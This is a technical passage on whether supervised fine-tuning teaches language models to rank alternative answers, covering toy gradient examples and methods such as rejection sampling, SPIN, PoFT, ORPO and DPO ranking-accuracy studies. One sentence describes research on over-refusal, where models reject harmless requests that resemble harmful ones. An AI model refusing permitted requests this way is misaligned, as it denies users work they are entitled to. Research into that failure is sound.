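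One preference pair can distinguish the two judges if it compares the accurate sentence with the false story. If the judge never mislabels, one label identifies the judge. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first judge prefers the accurate sentence with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12, so a label favouring that sentence multiplies the odds that the judge is the first one by 7.4. Several reward functions can also fit the same preference data, but this ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same best policy.

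In the same test, a model that can always write the rocket story does not need the missing order, because both judges rank that story first. The order matters when a model cannot produce the best answer and must give another. It also matters for RLHF, because the best policy for that objective weights every response by its reward.

The SFT loss doesn't rank the alternatives either. Suppose two models both give the demonstrated rocket story a probability of 0.4. One gives 0.5 to the accurate sentence and 0.1 to the false story, and the other does the reverse. Both models have a loss of 0.916 on the demonstration.

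### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far the expert has always written the best answer. Skalse and colleagues also define a less reliable, Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. If people wrote each answer with a probability proportional to $e^r$, those working for the first judge would write the rocket story 70.5% of the time, the accurate sentence 26.0% and the false story 3.5%. For the second judge, the last two figures would be swapped. Enough demonstrations would then show the order of all three answers, and SFT would learn it, since its optimum copies the frequencies in the data.

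How often different answers appear in the data can indicate how they rank, but this exception to the argument is hard to exploit. SFT datasets usually have one answer per prompt, so the evidence would have to come from similar prompts. Developers also try to remove weak answers before training, which removes evidence about how weak answers compare. Frequency is a guide to quality only if people make bad mistakes less often than small ones, which is not the case for popular misconceptions.

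Clean demonstrations contain no information about how the alternatives rank. Noisy ones may contain some, but a model that learns it through cross-entropy also learns to make the demonstrators' mistakes.

### One training step with three answers

Cross-entropy does penalize other answers, contrary to a blunter version of the argument. Each training step lowers the logit of every alternative to the demonstration.

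Suppose a user asks how to put out burning oil in a pan. The demonstrated answer is to turn off the heat and put a lid on the pan. Covering the pan with a fire blanket is an equally good answer, and pouring water on it is a dangerous one. For simplicity, we treat each complete answer as a single option with its own logit and take one gradient step of size 1. The last column shows the effect of a DPO step of the same size, with the fire blanket as the chosen response, water as the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$.

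| | Before training | After one SFT step | After one DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid (the demonstration) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Fire blanket | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Water | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Fire blanket divided by water | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.84 |

The SFT step does penalise the dangerous answer, water, lowering its probability from 0.30 to 0.23. But each alternative's logit falls by its current probability, so the fire blanket's falls by 0.5 and water's by only 0.3. This lowers the ratio of the good alternative's probability to the dangerous one's. If the model had started with water at 0.5 and the fire blanket at 0.3, the same step would have raised that ratio. In both cases the gap between the two alternatives narrows but their order stays the same, so the one the pretrained model favoured remains more likely.

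The DPO step raises the ratio, and it would do so by the same factor if water had been the more probable answer to begin with. (Only the direction is worth comparing, since the size of the change depends on $\beta$.)

An answer's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Suppose the model starts with the fire blanket at 0.98 and the lid and water at 0.01 each. One SFT step on the lid answer, which is safe, reduces the fire blanket to 0.91, and most of the lost probability goes to the lid. But the probability of water, the dangerous answer, also more than doubles, from 0.010 to 0.024, because its logit falls only slightly while the fire blanket's falls much further.

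In a real network the answers share parameters, so a lesson about lids may also change what the model says about water.

Rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward still does not rank the alternatives, because the fire blanket and the water both receive a reward of zero. *GFT* (2026) calls this formulation a degenerate case of reinforcement learning.

Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average over a group of sampled answers, so that answers below the average become less likely. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts this with SFT, where the baseline is zero and every demonstration has a reward of 1, so all demonstrations count equally. The paper's method uses the model's current probability of success on the prompt as the baseline. This gives demonstrations more influence on prompts where the model usually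 fails, but it still does not rank alternative answers to the same prompt.

### Three causes of mismatch

OpenAI's researchers had already explained in 2020 why likelihood is a poor stand-in for quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* names three causes.

Maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. If a model gives the target token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.693 whether the remaining probability went to a synonym or to a false date.

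Another is that training pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. The summaries in that project came from Reddit users who had summarised their own posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man who had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date asks for advice about his first one. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which misleads the reader, and SFT trains the model to write it. Labellers gave their top overall score to only 23% of these reference summaries. On a common dataset of news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. Targets like these are not the best responses described in Huawei's 2023 survey.

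The remaining cause is drift, which sets in when a model continues its own text. Drift has less to do with ranking, because on-policy training can reduce it without preference labels. *Why do we need RLHF?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers drift as an explanation for some made-up facts but finds its link to instruction following less obvious. However, it cites a distillation experiment in which training on self-generated text led to better instruction following than SFT.

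### Choosing the answers before training

The simplest response to this problem is to put developers' preferences into the dataset. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model or a checking program, and run ordinary SFT on the highest-scoring answers. They call this rejection sampling, and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) is a well-known version.

In the pan fire example, the model recommends water 30% of the time before training. If a judge always ranks water last and developers keep the best of four samples, water becomes a target only when all four samples recommend it, which happens 0.8% of the time. SFT on the selected answers will therefore make the model much safer. The loss has not changed, and the information that water is worse than the other two answers comes entirely from the judge. The method assumes that the judge is right and that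 the samples include good answers.

A developer can also weight answers instead of selecting them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as

$$J = \sum_{y:\,R(y) > 0} \mu(y)\, R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the answers came from and $R$ is the reward. Ordinary SFT is the case in which every reward is 1 and $\mu$ is fixed. With graded rewards, the weights can rank the answers that remain in the sum, but answers with negative rewards drop out of it. This keeps training stable, because an objective with negative terms can grow without limit as the model drives bad answers towards a probability of zero. The price is that the model has an incentive to stay near $\mu$, so it can improve only so far before developers have to draw new samples.

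*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous AI agents, states that filtering followed by SFT tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly on reasoning, and reports largely the same result in its own experiments. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### SFT as a bound on a reinforcement learning objective

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that SFT on filtered data already is a form of reinforcement learning, though a loose one. Their derivation starts from the average reward of the policy, rewritten as an average over answers from the data source $\mu$:

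$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right]$$

Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the fraction gives

$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

If the reward is 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the answers that passed, which SFT on filtered data maximises. The argument holds only if rewards are never negative and the policy gives probability only to answers that $\mu$ could have produced.

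The bound is exact when the policy equals $\mu$, so raising the bound from there cannot reduce the average reward below its starting value. The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is the pretrained distribution in the pan example, and a filter accepts the lid and the fire blanket. The average reward and its bound both start at 0.7. A model that recommends the lid 90% of the time and the fire blanket 10% has an average reward of 1, but its bound is only 0.20. SFT on the filtered data would settle at 29% for the lid and 71% for the fire blanket, because those are their shares of the accepted answers.

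The lack of a ranking is harmless when the accepted answers are equally good. Qin and Springenberg give an example with unequal choices, in which the right lever always pays out and the left lever pays out half the time. If the data source pulls both equally often, the successful attempts contain two right pulls for every left one. A model trained on them pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 83% of the time, when it could win every time.

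Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) multiplies each example's log-likelihood by $q/\mu$, where $q$ is a distribution that follows the model as it trains. If $q$ caught up with the model after each full round of training, the share of right pulls would go from 2/3 to 4/5 and then to 8/9. In practice, iw-SFT limits the weights because very uneven ones make training unstable. The paper also proposes sampling examples in proportion to their quality scores when a dataset has them.

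Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and did better than SFT on the same data. Wu and colleagues, who have a competing method, found a smaller benefit. On filtered maths data with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, iw-SFT averaged 31.9% and SFT 30.3%. With two Llama models, iw-SFT did worse than SFT on some tests.

In all these variants, the comparison between answers comes from the filter or the quality scores. Without them, the reward in the formula has to be the exact-match reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) assumes this reward when it restates the bound. SFT on plain demonstrations then maximises a bound on how often the model copies the demonstration, and this objective contains no ranking of the other answers.

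### The implicit reward of an SFT model

DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT learns the same kind of reward.

They begin with a standard aim in imitation learning, which is to bring the policy's distribution over contexts and next tokens as close as possible to the expert's. They add a KL penalty that holds the policy near the base model, then show that the whole problem is equivalent to a search over reward functions. For each candidate reward, the inner step is to find the best policy under the KL penalty, and that policy has the closed form that DPO also uses. Substituting it removes the inner step. If the distance between the distributions is the total variation distance, the remaining objective is

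$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\big[\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{terms treated as constants}$$

which is the SFT objective. The result depends on the choice of total variation, since other distances give other losses. It also depends on a simplifying assumption about the initial reward, which makes the starting model the best policy for that reward. In addition, the total variation formula takes this simple form only for rewards within a fixed range, which is −½ to ½ in the usual definition.

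Demonstrations carry no ranking of the alternatives, even though the implicit reward assigns a number to every answer. In the pan example, the order of the alternatives comes from the starting probabilities and has nothing to do with quality. After one SFT step, each answer's implicit reward, in units of $\beta$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This gives 0.83 for the lid, −0.27 for water and −0.47 for the fire blanket. The dangerous answer, water, ranks above the safe fire blanket only because it started with a lower probability.

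Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast, in which SFT moves the policy in the average direction of the demonstrations, while DPO moves it in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one.

In the final SFT objective, the base model appears only in a constant, so the gradient contains no KL penalty to keep the policy near it. They recommend a lower learning rate to compensate. In their largest reported gain, a model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. They measured this after a further stage of DPO, so it is evidence about how to prepare a model for preference training and does not show that SFT learned a ranking.

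Zhu and colleagues restore the KL term explicitly in anchored SFT, which adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the DFT loss. In the pan example, the penalty would move the ratio of fire blanket to water from 1.36 back towards 1.67. The information about the alternatives then comes from the base model, on the assumption that its ranking was worth keeping.

When Llama 2 7B was trained on 10,000 medical examples, adding a KL penalty to DFT raised the average score from 29.2% to 42.0%. But adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT lowered the score from 33.4% to 31.0%, so preserving the base model's order does not always help.

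### Comparing models on the same answer

Other researchers build a comparison around each demonstration without asking anyone to label a second answer. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object that cross-entropy treats all the examples in a dataset equally, whatever their quality. Their method, PoFT, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two models instead of two answers. It trains the target model to give each demonstration a higher likelihood than a set of existing chat models do:

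$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p - \log a\big)$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the target model assigns to the demonstration's tokens, and $a$ is the corresponding figure for the chat models. The gradient is the length-averaged SFT gradient multiplied by $a/(a+p)$. If $p$ is 0.4, the demonstration's weight is 0.6 when $a$ is 0.6 and 0.2 when $a$ is 0.1.

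The comparative information in PoFT comes from the likelihoods that the chat models assign to the demonstration. Other answers to the same prompt never enter the loss. As Fan and colleagues say, the method ranks models rather than data. It assumes that a chat model gives higher likelihoods to better answers, which is doubtful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that searching for high-probability outputs often improves quality but can also lead to repetition. An excellent but unusual answer may also have a low likelihood. One of the three chat models had trained on UltraChat, one of the datasets in the experiments, so its likelihoods on that dataset partly reflect familiarity.

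PoFT raised average scores across six benchmarks most when training on the OpenHermes dataset, from 61.9 to 63.5 for Mistral 7B and from 63.1 to 65.2 for Llama 3 8B. On the other two datasets, the gains were between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Fan and colleagues point out that the chat models' scores varied most on OpenHermes, which fits their explanation, since weights can only help if they differ between examples.

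### Comparing a demonstration with the model's own answer

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that pairs each demonstration with an answer the model writes itself. In each round, the latest version of the model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. Training then uses a loss of the same form as DPO, with the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one. The version that wrote the answers serves as the reference model.

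No person or reward model judges these pairs. The demonstration is assumed to be better than the model's response, which is sometimes clearly true. For example, one prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and gives buses as the traditional choice, whereas the model's response contains made-up percentages, with 55% going by car.

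The expected first step of each SPIN round is an ordinary SFT step on cross-entropy, scaled by a constant. The policy equals the reference model at the start of a round, so the gradient on each pair is proportional to a term that raises the probability of the demonstration plus a term that lowers the probability of the sampled answer. The second term averages to zero over everything the model might sample, because probabilities always add up to one. In the pan example, the expected first step would lower the probability of the fire blanket more than that of water, since the model samples the fire blanket more often. Later steps within a round differ from SFT.

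The optimum is also the same. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches it only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this limits what the method can achieve.

The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on UltraChat. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while two more epochs of SFT added less than one point. By the second round, the SPIN model also scored higher than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

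The starting model may have been weak for reasons other than a lack of comparisons, which would weaken this apparently strong evidence for self-generated comparisons. Fan and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on the same base model and dataset with different training settings and reached a score of 63.3. They also scored Chen and colleagues' starting model at 58.2, almost the same as in the SPIN paper, so the two sets of results seem comparable. Better settings for SFT may therefore have raised the score as much as four rounds of SPIN did.

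SPIN also mislabels the model's answer whenever it is as good as the demonstration or better. If the demonstration recommends a lid and the sampled answer recommends a fire blanket, SPIN labels the sampled answer as rejected and has no judge to correct the label.

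## What happens to worse responses during SFT

In the pan fire example, each answer had its own logit, so an SFT step on the lid answer lowered the logit of every alternative. A real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes the demonstration more likely can also make a worse answer more likely. Researchers check for this by pausing training at intervals and computing the log-probability of responses that are never included in the loss.

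### Rejected responses that rise with the chosen ones

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran such a check as a pilot study in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of AI assistant replies from the same conversation. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together during training, and some rejected responses were more likely than the chosen ones.

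Shared parameters explain the result better than the loss does. Both replies in an HH-RLHF pair come from AI assistants and respond to the same message, so they share much of their topic, tone and vocabulary. A model that learns to write like an assistant therefore becomes more likely to produce either reply. Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the loss, which they say does not directly penalize tokens outside the target, but the pan fire example showed that this is not quite right.

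A toy version of the moon-landing request shows how this works. Before SFT, the model replies with a list of similar requests 80% of the time, the sentence about the Sea of Tranquility 15% of the time and the rocket story 5% of the time. Each response has its own parameter, and the two real answers also share a parameter for answering the request instead of listing similar ones. The table shows the probabilities after gradient steps of size 1 on the rocket story.

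| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket story (the demonstration) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Sea of Tranquility (the worse answer) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| List of similar requests | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The worse answer doubles in probability at the first step, although it is never a target. The step raises the shared parameter by 0.80 and lowers the worse answer's own parameter by only 0.15. By the third step the model usually answers the request, so the shared parameter rises little further and the worse answer's probability falls. Whether SFT raises or lowers the probability of a worse answer can therefore depend on when training stops.

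### Which responses gain, and for how long

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe this process with a general formula. For a single predicted token, a training step on the example $(x, y)$ changes the log-probabilities for another input $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

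where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss on the logits, which is large when the model gives the target a low probability. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far a parameter update made for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$, so it is larger for inputs that the network processes in similar ways. $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A response gains only if its logits rise by more than this average.

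The calculation is more complicated for whole responses, because each token also depends on the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen1.5 models. They regularly measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 prompts from the training set.

| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
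|---|---|
| Its chosen response, which is the target | Rises throughout |
| Its rejected response, or a rewrite of the chosen one by ChatGPT | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A good response to a prompt outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random words, or the chosen response with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |
| The chosen response to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the target |

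The rejected responses follow the same course as the worse answer in the toy example. Early in training, $\mathcal{G}$ is large and every response that resembles the target gains probability. As the target becomes likely, $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks, and the unseen responses lose probability because probabilities must add up to one. Random words have little in common with the target, so they lose probability from the start. The pilot with OPT-350M may have captured only the early part of this process.

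The last row of the table is more worrying because it shows that training on questions A and B makes the answer to B more likely as a reply to A. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a "hypothetical explanation" for some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Style alone cannot account for the steady rise, since good responses from outside the training set soon start to become less likely. However, a complete answer to the wrong question can become many times more likely and still be too improbable for the model ever to write. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to find borrowed facts in the model's own output and trace them to particular training examples.

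### The odds-ratio penalty

Hong and colleagues respond to their pilot by adding a penalty on rejected responses to the SFT loss. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), starts with the average log-probability per token of a response with $m$ tokens:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$P_\theta$ is thus the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds of a response are

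$$\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Hong and colleagues read odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to produce the response than not. This would be true of odds computed from the probability of the whole response, but not of odds computed from a per-token average.

The penalty compares the odds of the two responses in a preference pair, and the full objective adds it to the SFT loss on the chosen response with a weight $\lambda$:

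$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

There is no reference model and no separate SFT stage, which halves the number of forward passes per batch compared with DPO. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the averages of the chosen and rejected responses, the gradient of the penalty is

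$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\delta \left( \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1 - P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1 - P_l} \right), \qquad \delta = \left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_l}\right)^{-1}$$

(The paper omits the leading minus sign.) The factor $\delta$ is close to 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds and approaches 0 as the chosen response's odds become much higher. The denominators amplify the gradient when a response is likely, not when it is unlikely, as the paper claims. The factor $1/(1-P)$ is about 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9.

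With $P_w = 0.4$, $P_l = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the SFT loss is 0.916 and the weighted penalty adds 0.124. The combined gradient raises $\log P_w$ with a weight of 1.16 and lowers $\log P_l$ with a weight of 0.14. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT, with a weak penalty on the rejected response.

On OPT-350M with $\lambda = 1$, ORPO made the rejected responses less likely and the chosen ones about as likely as in the pilot. On Mistral 7B with $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their likelihoods stayed close together, and the likelihood of the rejected responses did not fall.

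### Weak baselines in the ORPO comparison

Hong and colleagues evaluated ORPO on AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model: text-davinci-003 in AlpacaEval 1.0 and GPT-4 in AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses of several models. Zephyr β is a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face trained with SFT and then DPO.

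| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Zephyr β | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4 | 12.2 |

ORPO leads by more than 20 points on Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model. But the SFT baseline trained for one epoch and DPO for at most three more, while ORPO trained for up to ten. DPO also improved on SFT by only 2.3 points on version 1.0, where each score has a standard error of about 1.8, so DPO barely worked in this setup. When Hong and colleagues applied their SFT and DPO recipe to Llama 2 7B, the outputs were too poor to evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but a faulty recipe is at least as likely an explanation.

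ORPO's advantage nearly disappears against Zephyr β, a DPO model that other developers tuned. ORPO on the original data is 2.7 points behind on version 1.0 and 0.3 points ahead on version 2.0. This comparison is still confounded, because Zephyr also had SFT on a different dataset. When a reward model judged OPT models on HH-RLHF, ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons with DPO at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

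These results do not show that the benefit comes from making rejected responses less likely. Hong and colleagues trained their first Mistral model with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the setting at which the likelihood of rejected responses did not fall. They compared values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but did not test 0, which would have shown what the same number of epochs of SFT could achieve without the penalty.

### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

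A rise in a rejected response's probability matters less if the chosen response remains more probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

Their results let us compare two model families at each stage of training. Tülu 2 is fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, and Zephyr is based on Mistral 7B. The scores are percentages on pairs without ties, and guessing would give 50%.

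| Family and test data | Probability used | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Tülu 2, HH-RLHF | Whole response | 46.3 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| | Average per token | 52.1 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 to Tülu 2, Alpaca Farm | Whole response | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| | Average per token | 53.0 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Mistral to Zephyr, HH-RLHF | Whole response | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.5 |
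| | Average per token | 52.9 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Mistral to Zephyr, Alpaca Farm | Whole response | 40.6 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| | Average per token | 53.2 | 54.5 | 54.3 |

Neither stage changes ranking accuracy much, and the only change of more than two points is a drop after SFT. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses alone, as in the ORPO pilot, and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. This is the most direct measurement of what SFT teaches about worse responses. The result did not surprise the researchers, and it agrees with the mathematical argument about demonstrations.

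A pretrained model can already rank two responses correctly when they are easy to tell apart. On a synthetic dataset of instructions, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ranked 81.5% of pairs correctly by average token probability, and Llama 2 7B ranked 93.6% correctly before any fine-tuning.

The lack of progress after DPO is harder to explain, since DPO trains on comparisons. Zephyr's DPO pairs came from UltraFeedback, so a failure on other datasets might only reflect poor transfer. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, after which the model began to overfit.

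The explanation lies in the reference model. DPO rewards a change in the ratio of the two probabilities, and the loss can fall a long way before their order changes. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model minus the chosen response's, so that $c$ is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

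$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \leq -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.598 if $c$ is 2, to 0.127 if $c$ is 20, and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50. A $c$ of 20 need not reflect a strong error about quality, because ten extra tokens in the chosen response, each with a probability of 0.135, are enough to produce it.

Even perfect training would not correct every pair. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen response and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the best policy for RLHF or DPO satisfies

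$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When three in four raters prefer the chosen response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. That can reverse an error with $c$ up to 11, but not one with $c$ of 20. Real models fall far short of this ideal. On Alpaca Farm, whose validation pairs have votes from several people, four preference-trained models had whole-response ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, while the median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99% across a range of values of $\beta$.

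### Evidence from newer models

All these measurements come from models released by 2024, and later studies more often examine related effects than repeat the same tests. The closest parallel to DPO's failure to reorder pairs comes from *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images. Hallucinated tokens could remain the most probable after preference training on corrected answers that the model was unlikely to write itself. Training on the model's own answers suppressed these tokens more effectively.

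*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper studies only the first token of the response. Here again, training on one prompt changes the response to a similar prompt.

Because parameters are shared, an SFT update can also have effects beyond the training task. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been instruction-tuned, on four separate tasks. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, showed that SFT consistently disturbed features unrelated to the task. The autoencoders had been trained on the model before this fine-tuning, so they may describe the fine-tuned model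 less accurately. The experiment also did not measure the probabilities of better and worse answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object to using likelihood curves as evidence about DPO because the curves combine the push towards chosen responses with the push away from rejected ones. They separated the two by comparing each push with the direction that would make the final model's own answers more likely. In DPO on UltraFeedback with Pythia 2.8B, the push towards chosen responses contributed most in that direction on prompts like those in training. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the push away from rejected responses became the main contributor late in training, and Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. SFT has no push away from rejected responses, so this objection does not apply to its likelihood curves. Wang and colleagues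 also warn that the effect of one update may not persist over a whole training run. This applies to any one-step formula. During SFT, for example, rejected responses first become more likely and then less likely.

### Likelihood and generated text

The probability of a fixed response is a poor guide to what a model will write. Suppose SFT raises the average log-probability per token of a 100-token rejected response from −2.0 to −1.8. The whole response becomes about 485 million times more likely, but its probability is still only $e^{-180}$, so the model will almost certainly never generate it. Such a rise may mean that the model now writes similar bad answers more often, or only that it has learned the vocabulary and format.

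Total log-probability also tends to be higher for shorter responses. A 10-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token has a total of −15, which is higher than the −50 of a 50-token answer with a better average of −1.0. Chosen responses are usually longer, which helps to explain why the whole-response accuracies in the table are below 50%. Averaging by token removes the penalty for length, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from the averaged probabilities, so these averages do not describe how a model generates text. A correct answer in unusual words can also be less likely than a wrong one in common phrases.

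Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated answers by sampling 500 responses at several points during DPO on Pythia 2.8B. A GPT-4-based judge compared these responses with the reference model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

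## Controlled comparisons of SFT and preference training

To test whether training without comparisons harms the finished model, researchers train the same model in different ways and have judges compare the answers. They cannot rely on likelihoods, because a model can get better at ranking responses by probability and still write worse answers.

### Human feedback against a larger supervised model

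*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study, compared models trained only to reproduce Reddit users' summaries with models trained further against a reward model. Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, and 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times as large.

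A model that copied the Reddit users perfectly would win about half of these comparisons, because its summaries would be as good as theirs on average. An SFT model could win more than half, because the researchers took the most probable token at each step, which can filter out some of the users' odder choices. The large supervised model won slightly less than half, while the small model trained with feedback won well over half with a tenth of the parameters.

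Labellers may have preferred summaries from the models trained with feedback partly because they were longer. The researchers kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but these models still learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers preferred them to the references about 5 percentage points less often, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and a supervised model of the same size. The correction may be too strict, because longer summaries can cover more of the post, and coverage was where labellers saw the most improvement. Labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and 20% of those from the supervised model.

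The experiment shows that the whole procedure works, but not which part is responsible. The feedback models started from the supervised ones and also used about 65,000 human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning on their own summaries. The summaries that labellers preferred may also have been better examples to copy than the ones Reddit users wrote. In that case, more SFT on better summaries might have worked just as well.

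### SFT on the chosen responses

The obvious test is to run SFT on only the chosen response in each preference pair. The model is then trained on the same prompts and chosen responses as a DPO model, but not on the rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues included this baseline in their 2023 DPO paper and found that, on Reddit summaries, it did not improve much on the initial SFT model.

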